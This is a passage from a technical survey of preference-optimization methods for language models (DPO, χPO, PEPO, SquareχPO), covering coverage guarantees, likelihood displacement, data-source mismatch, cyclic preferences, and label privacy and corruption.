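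Several research groups have tried to make DPO pessimistic by adding a supervised term, which rewards the policy for keeping the reference model's responses likely. Huang and colleagues show that this fails on the same construction. The two candidate policies differ only in which rare response they favour, and the reference model gives the two responses equally often, so the supervised term has the same value for both policies and can't break the tie. The term works if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. In the one-prompt example, the average of the two candidates gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5. Adding the supervised term leads DPO to choose this average, and the resulting policy has a regret of only about 0.002 at $\beta = 0.1$. But the existing guarantees for the method assume a convex class, and the reward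 functions a neural network can represent don't generally form one.

### When every recorded response becomes less likely

The four-response example is also the case, mentioned earlier, in which DPO makes every recorded response less likely. The data contain only the safe response and the filler, and people prefer the safe one 62 percent of the time. Yet at $\beta = 0.1$, DPO cuts the safe response's probability from 50 to 6 percent and the filler's from 40 to 0.03 percent. The loss depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities, which the policy gets right even though the probability they lost has gone to a response that nobody judged.

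This happens because the class of reward functions is so restricted. Both candidates rate one of the rare responses as excellent, so a learner that fits the comparisons must also draw a conclusion about a response that doesn't appear in them. DPO lowers the safe response's probability whenever $\beta$ is below $1/(2\log(n-1))$, which is 0.23 for $n = 10$. χPO raises it to 72 percent at $\beta = 0.1$, but lowers it when $\beta$ is below about $1/(2(n + \log n - 1))$, or 0.044 for $n = 10$. With $n = 10{,}000$ comparisons, the thresholds are about 0.054 for DPO and 0.00005 for χPO, so χPO has a far wider range of safe settings.

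In real models, the same symptom can have another cause. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, which rules out many of the usual explanations. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

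Their explanation is geometric. A language model scores each token by comparing the token's vector with an internal vector that represents the text so far. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so a step that moves the internal vector away from "Never" also moves it away from much of what makes "No" likely. The remaining movement is along the difference between the two token vectors, which may happen to align with an unrelated or even opposite token. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors that identifies the training pairs contributing most to the fall.

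Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Many of the training pairs consisted of two refusals, and training moved probability from the preferred refusal to harmful answers. Removing pairs with high similarity scores prevented this more effectively than adding a supervised term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several other papers that attribute the problem to similar pairs, though they measure similarity in different ways. It also connects the problem to DPO's poor results on mathematics, where few responses are correct, so probability taken from one is unlikely to move to another.

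The decline in the likelihood of preferred responses can also persist. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four passes through the data. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6 percent became less likely again in each of the next three. With their own loss, which counters the decline more strongly as a preferred response becomes less likely, the figure was 4.2 percent.

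There is little reason to expect a chi-squared penalty to solve the geometric problem. At the start of training every density ratio is 1, so χPO weights the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses equally, and its first steps point in the same direction as DPO's. The stronger penalty matters later, if the displaced probability accumulates on a response that was rare under the reference model.

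### KL with explicit pessimism

In all of these failures, the KL penalty is the method's only safeguard. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the KL penalty and adds pessimism separately. It mainly studies numerical rewards rather than comparisons, but extends the results to Bradley–Terry preferences.

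Their method fits a reward function by least squares, subtracts a bonus from each response's score, and then applies the usual exponential formula for the best KL-penalized policy. The bonus depends on how much two candidate reward functions can disagree about a response while agreeing on the reference model's typical output. In symbols, it is proportional to the square root of

$$\sup_{g,h}\ \frac{\big(g(x,y) - h(x,y)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(g-h)^2\big]},$$

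where $g$ and $h$ range over the candidate reward functions.

In the four-response example, the two candidates agree on the safe response and the filler, so the bonus is zero for those responses. The candidates differ by 1 on each rare response, and their mean squared difference under the reference model is 0.1, so the ratio is 10. With the theorem's constants, the bonus is far larger than any possible reward and rules out both rare responses. The exponential formula at $\beta = 0.1$ then gives the safe response 99.5 percent of the time, and the regret is about 0.003. An ordinary KL penalty works well here once something else identifies the scores that the data don't support.

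Zhao and colleagues prove that this method needs only single-policy coverage. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about $D/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, where $D$ measures coverage by averaging the ratio above over that policy's responses. They also prove that no method can avoid depending on coverage under a KL penalty.

The proven guarantee looks much better for penalties whose function $f$ is strongly convex, meaning that its second derivative never drops below some positive constant. About $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples are then enough, with no bonus and no coverage condition. The chi-squared divergence is strongly convex because $f'' = 1$ everywhere, and so is χPO's mixed penalty, with $f'' = 1 + 1/z$. The KL divergence is not, because its $f'' = 1/z$ approaches zero as the ratio $z$ grows.

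Simulations agreed with the theory. In two-option problems the error fell in proportion to $1/n$ under both penalties. In a problem with 100 options, worse coverage raised the error under the KL penalty but made almost no difference under the chi-squared penalty once the sample was large. A test on images of handwritten digits gave similar results.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) points out that the strongly convex result doesn't cover the forward KL divergence. The curvature of that penalty can depend on the probability of the reference model's rarest response, in which case standard arguments again require all-policy coverage.

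### What counts as success

These results are consistent with the χPO theorem, in which coverage matters even with a chi-squared penalty, because Huang and colleagues measure true reward, while Zhao and colleagues measure true reward minus the penalty. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark is the policy that maximizes this penalized objective.

To see why coverage drops out, let $e$ be the error of the learned reward on a response. A policy trained on the learned reward falls short of the best penalized value by at most

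$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2] \quad \text{(chi-squared)}, \qquad \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[e^2] \quad \text{(KL)},$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy for some reward between the true one and the learned one. Under a chi-squared penalty, an error of $e$ changes a response's density ratio by at most about $e/\beta$. Under a KL penalty the change is also proportional to the ratio itself, so errors do most harm on responses that the policy already favours. The data control the average of $e^2$ under the reference model, but say little about its average under $\tilde\pi$ if $\tilde\pi$ favours responses that the data lack.

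The chi-squared bound needs no coverage assumption partly because its benchmark is modest. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$ in the four-response example, the chi-squared benchmark produces the good rare response only about 0.03 percent of the time, even though that response is worth twice as much as the safe one. Zhao and colleagues explain that both the learned policy and the benchmark stay close to the reference model, so the learned policy can't fall far short of the benchmark.

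A developer who cares about true reward has to add back what the penalty costs. For any comparator $\pi^*$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \text{penalized shortfall} + \beta\, D(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D$ is whichever divergence the method uses. For chi-squared, $D$ is $(C^{\pi^*}-1)/2$, so the regret is at most

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}{2\beta} + \frac{\beta\,(C^{\pi^*}-1)}{2}.$$

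With the best $\beta$ this equals $\sqrt{(C^{\pi^*}-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}$. The penalty term brings coverage back into the expression, but only the comparator's coverage. Since the mean squared error falls as $1/n$, the regret falls as $1/\sqrt n$. The two papers' results are consistent when both use the same measure.

The same conversion shows how well a plain KL penalty can do. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no density ratio exceeds $e^{1/\beta}$, so the average of $e^2$ under $\tilde\pi$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times its average under the reference model. Taking the latter to be $1/n$, the regret is at most

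$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{2\beta n} + \beta \log C^{\pi^*}.$$

The exponential prevents $\beta$ from falling much below $1/\log n$. At $\beta = 2/\log n$, the first term is $(\log n)/(4\sqrt n)$ and the second is $2\log C^{\pi^*}/\log n$. A plain KL penalty therefore converges, but at the $1/\log n$ rate that Proposition A.1 shows is unavoidable in the worst case.

With explicit pessimism, the exponential disappears. The regret is then at most twice the comparator's average bonus plus $\beta \log C^{\pi^*}$, and a developer can make $\beta$ tiny. The average bonus falls as $1/\sqrt n$ if the data cover the comparator, so KL with a valid bonus matches the rate for chi-squared.

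What a developer can't have is the faster $1/n$ rate for true reward. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, worked out where that rate stops. They consider $S$ prompts with $A$ possible responses each, and let $C$ be the largest density ratio of the best penalized policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest worst-case shortfall that any method can achieve is

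$$\frac{SAC}{\beta n} \ \text{ if } \beta \ge \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}} \ \text{ if } \beta \text{ is smaller}.$$

For one prompt, 100 responses, $C = 10$ and a million samples, the change comes at a $\beta$ of about 0.03. At $\beta = 0.1$ the shortfall is about 0.01, and for any $\beta$ below 0.03 it is about 0.03. As the penalty weakens, the penalized objective approaches the true reward and the problem becomes as hard as ordinary reward maximization. (The factor $A$ makes these formulas useless for language models if one takes them literally, because the number of possible responses is astronomical.)

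The coverage condition also depends on $\beta$, because a weaker penalty lets the best policy move further from the reference model. For this reason, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), which studies the fast rate for sequences of decisions, adds a subscript for the penalty strength to its coverage coefficient.

Whether a KL penalty is enough in practice depends on whether anyone can compute a valid bonus. Zhao and colleagues' formula requires a search over pairs of reward functions for every response. They point to heuristics that approximate the formula for neural networks, but their proof doesn't cover a heuristic that underestimates the uncertainty. Huang and colleagues argue that nobody can implement such bonuses faithfully for large language models. A chi-squared penalty needs only the two probabilities that DPO already computes.

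## What if the data do not fit the theory's assumptions?

The χPO theorem assumes that the reference model generated both responses in every comparison, that a single reward function explains people's choices, and that the dataset records those choices correctly. Real data can violate all three assumptions. Many public datasets contain responses from other models, groups of people can have preferences that no reward function reproduces, and labels can be wrong or deliberately scrambled for privacy.

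### Responses from other models

UltraFeedback, a common dataset for preference training, has four responses to each prompt. The responses come from a pool of language models that includes closed ones such as GPT-4, which also scored them. The usual version for preference training labels the top-scoring response as preferred and one of the other three as rejected. A developer who trains a small open model on these pairs is using text that the model didn't write, and can't calculate how likely that text was under the models that did write it, because the closed models' probabilities aren't public.

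If the data did not come from the reference model, χPO's penalty can be wrong, because it uses the reference model's probabilities to measure how much evidence the data hold about each response. Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the data source gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, a policy's average reward error grows with the square root of $\sum_y \pi^2/\mu$, but χPO penalizes $\sum_y \pi^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is too weak for a response that the reference model gives often and the data source gives rarely. In the opposite case, it holds the policy back from a response that the data cover well.

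A mild mismatch does little harm. If $\mu$ is at least $\pi_{\text{ref}}/K$ for every response, then $\sum_y \pi^2/\mu$ is at most $K$ times the sum that χPO penalizes, and the proof still holds with $n/K$ comparisons in place of $n$. If the reference model wrote a random tenth of the responses and the pairs are random, $K$ is at most 10. But if it wrote none of them, $K$ can be enormous. When a source makes each token of a 200-token response 10 percent less likely than the reference model does, the whole response becomes about 1.4 billion times less likely, and $K$ must be at least that large.

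*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* reports an EPFL experiment on mismatch between the reference model and the data source. It used three responses with average rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1, and the data source gave the best response 93 percent of the time. χPO did better than DPO when the reference model had the same probabilities as the source. The reference model was then changed to one that gave the best response only 0.025 percent of the time and one of the others 99.95 percent. With $\beta = 0.001$, χPO then failed to find the best response, although the data held more evidence about it than about the others.

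Better reward estimates would not have fixed this. Even if the reward gap of 0.5 were known exactly, the best χPO policy at that $\beta$ would raise the probability of the best response by a factor of about 495, to only 12 percent. A $\beta$ ten times smaller would let the policy give that response almost always, but would weaken the protection against reward errors. DPO, by contrast, failed because the two worse responses were rare in the data, so it could overrate one of them.

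### PEPO

The EPFL researchers propose Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), which can be used without knowing $\mu$. It splits the comparisons into $L$ equal parts and trains a separate DPO policy on each. Every policy is a small set of weights added to one shared, frozen model, so several policies need little more memory than one. The loss also adds a positive number $\lambda$ to the reward gap inside DPO's sigmoid, so a policy can fit the same choices with a slightly smaller gap.

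To answer a prompt, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any of the policies gives each response and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell}\ \pi_\ell(y \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}.$$

The term $\zeta_\ell(x)$ puts the policies on a common scale. It is the average of policy $\ell$'s $\log z$ over the responses to prompt $x$ in the other parts of the data.

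Leaving $\zeta$ aside, suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 60, 10 and 30 percent, and another gives them 50, 45 and 5 percent. PEPO takes the lower probability for each response, which gives 50, 10 and 5 percent, and rescales these to 77, 15 and 8 percent. A plain average would give 55, 27.5 and 17.5 percent, so PEPO puts more weight on the first response, where the policies agree most.

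Disagreement between policies replaces the density ratio used in χPO. If the data contain many comparisons involving a response, each part of the data has enough of them to produce a similar estimate. If there are few, the estimates vary more, and the lowest is probably below the true value. The method is weakest when a response appears in none of the parts. Policies that start from the same model may extrapolate to it in the same way, and then taking the minimum gives little protection.

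The guarantee covers only the tabular case, where the policy has a separate adjustable probability for every response to every prompt and learns nothing about one response from another. With $|\mathcal X|$ prompts, $|\mathcal A|$ responses and $N$ comparisons, the PEPO paper gives the bound

$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\pi_{\text{out}}) \;\le\; \tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{C^*\, e^{R_{\max}}\, |\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

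where $J_\beta$ is the true reward minus the KL penalty, and $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors and powers of $R_{\max}$. The coefficient $C^*$ is the comparator's concentrability with $\mu$ in place of the reference model, so this is a single-policy guarantee. (A second bound, which is better when $\beta$ is large, falls as $1/(\beta N)$.)

In the same tabular setting, χPO's bound grows with $|\mathcal A|$ under the square root instead of $|\mathcal A|^2$. But χPO requires a reference model that matches the data source, and its bound scales with the square root of $C^*$ only if $\beta$ is tuned to the comparator. PEPO's bound scales with the square root for every comparator at any $\beta$.

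For a language model, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible responses, which makes the bound too large to be informative. The theory also requires at least $3.5\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$ policies. With a 5 percent chance of failure, that is 19 policies for one prompt with three possible responses, and more than 80 for 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible responses each. The experiments on language models used two to four. With three policies, the proof guarantees only that the chance of all of them overrating a given response relative to another is at most 42 percent.

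The printed proof is also incomplete. It assumes that the fitted reward difference for each pair of responses can be chosen freely to match that pair's win count. But under a single policy, the difference between the first and third responses must equal the difference between the first and second plus the difference between the second and third. Differences that match noisy win counts generally don't add up this way, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

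### PEPO and χPO on UltraFeedback

The researchers trained four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. They used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to compare each trained model's answers to 805 prompts with the initial model's answers. DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes through the data and then dropped. PEPO used three policies for the Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models, and its win rate rose and then levelled off. Using more policies made the smaller models worse, probably because each policy then had less data.

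χPO was a baseline for two of the models, but not for the 34-billion-parameter one. The table gives each method's win rate at its best pass through the data. SFT+DPO is DPO with an added supervised term.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1 ± 1.5% | 70.7 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 1.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2 ± 1.2% | 82.8 ± 1.3% | 72.4 ± 1.6% |

PEPO's lead of about five points is larger than the sampling error from the choice of prompts. However, every result comes from one training seed, and the only reported $\beta$ is 0.1 for both PEPO and χPO. PEPO also runs several policies for every token it generates, while χPO runs one. A comparison with a plain average of several DPO or χPO policies would have shown how much of the lead comes from taking the minimum.

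The PEPO paper attributes χPO's lower score to the mismatch between UltraFeedback and the reference model. The evidence for this comes from the three-response test, since the researchers didn't repeat the language-model comparison with responses from the reference model. χPO improved both models substantially even though the data didn't meet the assumptions behind its guarantee.

PEPO is also awkward to use. Exact sampling draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that response, divided by the probability the sampled policy gives it. As training went on, the policies' probabilities for whole responses diverged, and almost every draw was rejected. Evaluating a model this way took about 80 hours on one A100 GPU. The main experiments therefore take the minimum token by token, which cut the time to about 1.25 hours. The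 researchers show that this version is even more pessimistic, but they don't bound how large its reward errors can be. Neither version produces a single set of weights, so a developer can't use the result as the starting point for more training.

### Preferences that no reward explains

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people usually prefer response A to B and B to X, they must also usually prefer A to X. A group can violate this even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, B, X, another third rank them B, X, A, and the rest rank them X, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to X, and two-thirds prefer X to A, a cycle that no assignment of rewards can produce.

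A general preference model drops the reward and allows any probability $P(a \succ b \mid x)$ that people prefer $a$ to $b$, as long as $P(a \succ b \mid x)$ and $P(b \succ a \mid x)$ add up to one. It then needs another definition of the best policy. Huang and colleagues use the minimax winner, the policy with the highest win rate against its most successful rival:

$$\pi_{\text{MW}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

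In the cycle, the minimax winner gives each response a third of the time, and every rival wins half of the comparisons against it. A policy that always gives A would lose to X two-thirds of the time. If some response beats all the others, the minimax winner always gives that response.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this standard. Because preferences are symmetric, it equals $4(w - \tfrac12)$, where $w$ is the highest win rate any rival achieves against the policy. The gap is 0 for a minimax winner and 2 for a policy that some rival beats in every comparison.

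Single-policy coverage no longer guarantees that an algorithm can find an approximate minimax winner. Huang and colleagues' Theorem 7.1 gives two problems in which the data cover a minimax winner well, with a concentrability coefficient of at most 2. Yet for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the two problems.

Their construction has four responses. The reference model gives A half the time and B half the time, and never gives X or Y. All pairs are evenly matched except those that include Y:

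| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| A against Y | even | always loses |
| B against Y | always loses | even |
| X against Y | always wins | always loses |

Always giving A is a minimax winner in the first problem, and always giving B is one in the second. But the data consist of coin flips between A and B in both problems, so a learner can't determine which problem it faces, however much data it has. If it chooses either A or B, it may lose every time to Y. Always choosing Y is no safer, because X beats Y in the first problem.

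Working the example out exactly gives a stronger result than the theorem states. The safest policy in the worst case gives B half the time and X and Y a quarter of the time each. In either problem, some rival then beats it 62.5 percent of the time, a duality gap of 1/2. (A gap of 1/8 corresponds to a rival that wins 53 percent of the time.)

When preferences come from a reward, the quality of a well-covered policy depends only on its own responses, which the data contain. Without a reward, it also depends on how those responses compare with those of every other possible policy, including responses absent from the data. Neither chi-squared regularization nor any other penalty can supply the missing comparisons.

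### Iterative χPO

Since single-policy coverage can't suffice, Huang and colleagues look for a condition weaker than covering every policy. Their method, Iterative χPO, first uses the $n$ labelled comparisons to fit a preference function $\hat\ell(x,a,b)$, which estimates $2P(a \succ b \mid x) - 1$. It then improves the policy by self-play. In each round, the reward for a response is its expected score under $\hat\ell$ against a response sampled from the current policy. The next policy maximizes this reward minus the mixed chi-squared penalty for leaving the reference model and a further penalty for leaving the current policy.

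As in χPO, the link function $z + \log z$ turns each update into a supervised learning problem, here a regression on $m$ unlabeled pairs of responses sampled from the reference model. At the end, the method picks a policy at random from all the rounds.

To state the guarantee, take any limit $D \ge 1$ on the chi-squared divergence from the reference model. Let $s(D)$ be how much better the best rival of the learned policy does than the best rival within that limit. Then, with high probability,

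$$\text{duality gap} \;\lesssim\; \min_{D \ge 1}\big\{ s(D) + D\,(e_n + e_m)\big\}.$$

Here $e_n = \log(|\mathcal L||\Pi|/\delta)/\sqrt n$ is the error from the labelled comparisons, and $e_m = V_{\max}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/\sqrt m$ is the error from the unlabelled pairs. The class of candidate preference functions is $\mathcal L$. The theorem also requires counterparts of χPO's assumptions about realizability and bounded implicit rewards, and realizability must hold for every update.

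The bound is small if the data cover some rival that does nearly as well against the learned policy as the best rival does. This condition, local coverage, allows other policies to be badly covered, as long as they don't beat the learned policy by much more than the covered ones do. In the impossible example, the reference model never gives X or Y, so a rival that uses either has infinite divergence, and $s(D)$ can stay large for every $D$.

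If every policy has a divergence of at most $D$, $s(D)$ is zero, and the bound guarantees a duality gap of $\varepsilon$ with a number of comparisons proportional to $D^2/\varepsilon^2$. (Huang and colleagues write $D/\varepsilon^2$, but their bound grows in proportion to $D$, not its square root.) Local coverage is hard to check in advance because it depends on the true preferences and on the policy the method learns.

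The number of rounds in the theorem is $mn/(nV_{\max}^2 + m)$. With 10,000 labelled comparisons, 10,000 unlabelled pairs and $V_{\max} = 2$, this gives 2,000 rounds, and each round requires a separate regression over the policy class. Huang and colleagues' experiments cover only basic χPO.

### Wrong or private labels

*SquareχPO*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, deals with labels that are wrong or have been altered to protect the privacy of the people who gave them. It keeps χPO's link function and clipping but replaces the log loss, $-\log p$, with the squared error $(1-p)^2$, known in forecasting as the Brier score. Here $p$ is the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the recorded choice.

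The motivation for replacing the log loss with the Brier score is that the Brier score never exceeds 1, while the log loss has no upper limit, so one wrong label can do more damage under the log loss. This is a good argument against the log loss in DPO, but a weaker one in χPO, where clipping already caps the log loss at $\log(1 + e^{2R_{\max}})$. The cap is about 2.1 when $R_{\max} = 1$ and about 20 when $R_{\max} = 10$, the setting for χPO in the UltraFeedback experiments.

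The gradients of the two losses differ more than their caps suggest. If the policy gives the recorded choice a 1 percent chance, the gradient with respect to the reward gap has a magnitude of 0.99 under the log loss but only about 0.02 under the squared loss. With the squared loss, a label therefore has little influence on a policy that confidently disagrees with it, whether the label or the policy is wrong.

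#### Privacy for labels

A person's choice between two responses can reveal private information. Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, protects that information by randomly flipping some of the labels that record these choices before the developer sees them. Each label stays unchanged with probability $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. On average, 73 percent of labels stay unchanged with $\varepsilon = 1$, and 62 percent with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. This is a form of local differential privacy, which is called "local" because people don't have to trust the developer with their true labels.

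If we write the labels as $+1$ and $-1$, random flipping shrinks their average by a factor of

$$c(\varepsilon) = \frac{e^\varepsilon + 1}{e^\varepsilon - 1},$$

which is 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 4.1 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Without a correction, $\varepsilon = 1$ would make a true reward gap of 2 look like a gap of 0.74. SquareχPO multiplies each label by $c(\varepsilon)$ before computing the squared error, and this restores the right average.

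The statistical term in χPO's regret bound therefore grows by a factor of $c(\varepsilon)$. Matching the accuracy of clean labels takes $c(\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is about 5 times as many for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 17 times for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The regret still falls as $1/\sqrt n$ and depends only on the comparator's coverage. *SquareχPO* contrasts this with an earlier robust version of DPO for randomly flipped labels, which had a guaranteed rate of $n^{-1/4}$ even for linear models.

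#### Corruption before or after privacy

Random flips at a known rate are easy to correct on average. Huber corruption is harder. With probability $\alpha$, a label comes from an arbitrary distribution that the developer doesn't know, perhaps because an annotator was careless or someone tampered with the data. Combining corruption with randomized response gives the bounds

$$\text{corruption first:}\quad \kappa\left(c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\alpha}\right),$$

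$$\text{privacy first:}\quad \kappa\left(c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\alpha\, c(\varepsilon)}\right),$$

up to a constant, where $\kappa = e^{2R_{\max}}(V_{\max}/R_{\max})\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ and $\beta$ suits the comparator.

The order of corruption and scrambling matters because of the rescaling. Suppose a malicious annotator gives false answers, and randomized response then scrambles them along with everyone else's. The scrambling shrinks the false signal by a factor of $c(\varepsilon)$, and the rescaling restores it to its original size. But if an attacker changes labels in the developer's database after the scrambling, the false signal starts at full strength, and the rescaling makes it $c(\varepsilon)$ times larger. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, corruption can shift the average label by at most 0.2 in the first case and about 0.5 in the second,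 on a scale from −1 to 1. In both cases, 0.1 of the shift comes from losing the honest labels. A developer can use the same algorithm without knowing which case applies. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the second case is harder, although a matching result for estimating averages suggests that it is.

The corruption term doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, and its coefficient $\kappa$ is large. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $V_{\max} = 2$ and $C^{\pi^*} = 10$, $\kappa$ is about 47. Even if the hidden constant is 1, the bound guarantees a regret below 0.5 only if fewer than about one label in 8,700 is corrupt. The researchers believe that a sharper analysis could replace $\sqrt\alpha$ with $\alpha$, which would raise the tolerable share of corrupt labels to about 1 percent.

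#### Privacy for whole records

Prompts and responses can be private as well. In the central model of privacy, people trust the developer with the raw data, and the released policy must not reveal much about any one record. Changing one record (a prompt, its responses and its label) may alter the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$.

SquareχPO meets this requirement by choosing the policy at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon L/8}$, where $L$ is the total squared loss. Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and each record contributes between 0 and 4 to the loss. Changing one record therefore changes a policy's weight by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. The sum of all the weights also changes by at most this factor, so the probability of choosing any given policy changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This argument requires a bounded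 loss.

In the bound, $1 + 1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ replaces $c(\varepsilon)$, and the corruption term is $\sqrt\alpha$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the new factor is about 4, compared with 20 for local privacy. But nobody knows how to sample efficiently from this distribution over the weights of a large network. The researchers present the result as a benchmark for future algorithms.

The same changes also apply to general preferences. Iterative χPO uses labels only to fit the preference function, so the private version modifies that fitting step and leaves the self-play unchanged.

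#### A small experiment

The experiment in *SquareχPO* trained GPT2-large on 1,697 synthetic comparisons that GPT-4o wrote about financial decisions, in which the lower-risk option was always preferred. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, about 40 percent of the labels were wrong when corruption came first and 44 percent when privacy came first. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before preference training.

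| Order | χPO win rate | SquareχPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption first | 64.2% | 67.0% |
| Privacy first | 59.8% | 60.0% |

Both methods did worse when privacy came first, as the theory predicts. The evidence that the squared loss helps is weak. The paper reports standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05 over five seeds. These are almost certainly 2 to 5 percentage points, since one answer out of about 170 test prompts changes the win rate by 0.6 points. If so, SquareχPO's lead of 2.8 points is no larger than the variation between seeds, and its lead of 0.2 points is negligible. The data also violate the assumption that the responses come from the reference model, because GPT-4o wrote them and the reference model was a fine-tuned GPT2-large.

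## What happens when χPO is trained on language models?

χPO puts the density ratio $z$ itself into the loss, where DPO uses only its logarithm, and over a long response $z$ can become astronomically large or vanishingly small. Huang and colleagues found that this can make training unstable, so most of their experiments used a different link from the one in their theorem.

### The modified link

If every token of a 200-token response becomes 60 percent more likely, $z$ is about $10^{41}$, which exceeds the 32-bit floating-point maximum of about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. If every token becomes 40 percent less likely, $z$ is about $10^{-44}$, where 32-bit arithmetic has lost nearly all its precision. The logarithms of these two values are about 94 and −102, which 32-bit numbers can represent easily.

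Training can go wrong long before a number overflows, because χPO weights a response's gradient by $1 + z$. Suppose a batch has 64 comparisons and every ratio $z$ is close to 1, except that one 50-token rejected response has become 22 percent more likely at each token. Its ratio is about 22,000, so it contributes well over a hundred times as much to the gradient as the other 63 comparisons combined.

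Huang and colleagues therefore trained with the link

$$\tilde\phi(z) = \exp\big(\text{clip}_{[-88,\,20]}(\alpha \log z)\big) + \gamma \log z,$$

where the clip keeps $\alpha \log z$ between −88 and 20. In code:

```
def link(log_z, alpha, gamma):
    return exp(clip(alpha * log_z, -88, 20)) + gamma * log_z
```

With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and no clipping, this is the original link, $z + \log z$. The experiments used $\alpha$ values of 1/4 and 1, and $\gamma$ values of 0.1 and 1.

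#### The exponent

Without clipping, the first term is $z^\alpha$. It comes from a penalty proportional to the average of $z^\alpha$ under the policy, which is the average density ratio at $\alpha = 1$ and the average fourth root of that ratio at $\alpha = 1/4$. The fourth root eventually grows faster than a logarithm, so for very large ratios the penalty at $\alpha = 1/4$ is larger than a KL penalty but far smaller than a chi-squared penalty.

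The table shows how much less, assuming a true reward gap of 1 and a rejected response that stays at a ratio of 1. It gives the ratio that the preferred response must reach before the difference in implicit rewards equals the true gap.

| Link | β = 0.05 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\log z$ | 485 million | $7 \times 10^{86}$ |
| $z^{1/4} + 0.1 \log z$ | 150,000 | 1.6 billion |
| $z^{1/4} + \log z$ | 16,000 | 1.1 billion |
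| χPO, $z + \log z$ | 18 | 196 |

The limit on the ratio is roughly $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$ for the original link and the fourth power of that for $\alpha = 1/4$. The second limit is much weaker, but it still grows polynomially in $R_{\max}/\beta$, while DPO's grows exponentially.

Huang and colleagues say that a version of their guarantee holds for the smaller exponent, with "slightly worse statistical rates", but they don't write out the proof. The rates look more than slightly worse. The original proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which needs a bound on the average of $z^2$ under the reference model. With $\alpha = 1/4$, the penalty no longer bounds that average, and the proof has to use Hölder's inequality, which involves the fifth power of the error. If the errors are bounded, the resulting bound on regret falls as $n^{-1/5}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the bound takes 32 times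 as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

#### The gradient and the clipping

Away from the clipping limits, the new link weights a response's gradient by $\alpha z^\alpha + \gamma$. Smaller exponents make this weight grow slowly.

| $\log z$ | $z$ | DPO | α = 1, γ = 1 | α = 1/4, γ = 1 | α = 1/4, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
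| 5 | 148 | 1 | 149 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1 | 22,000 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
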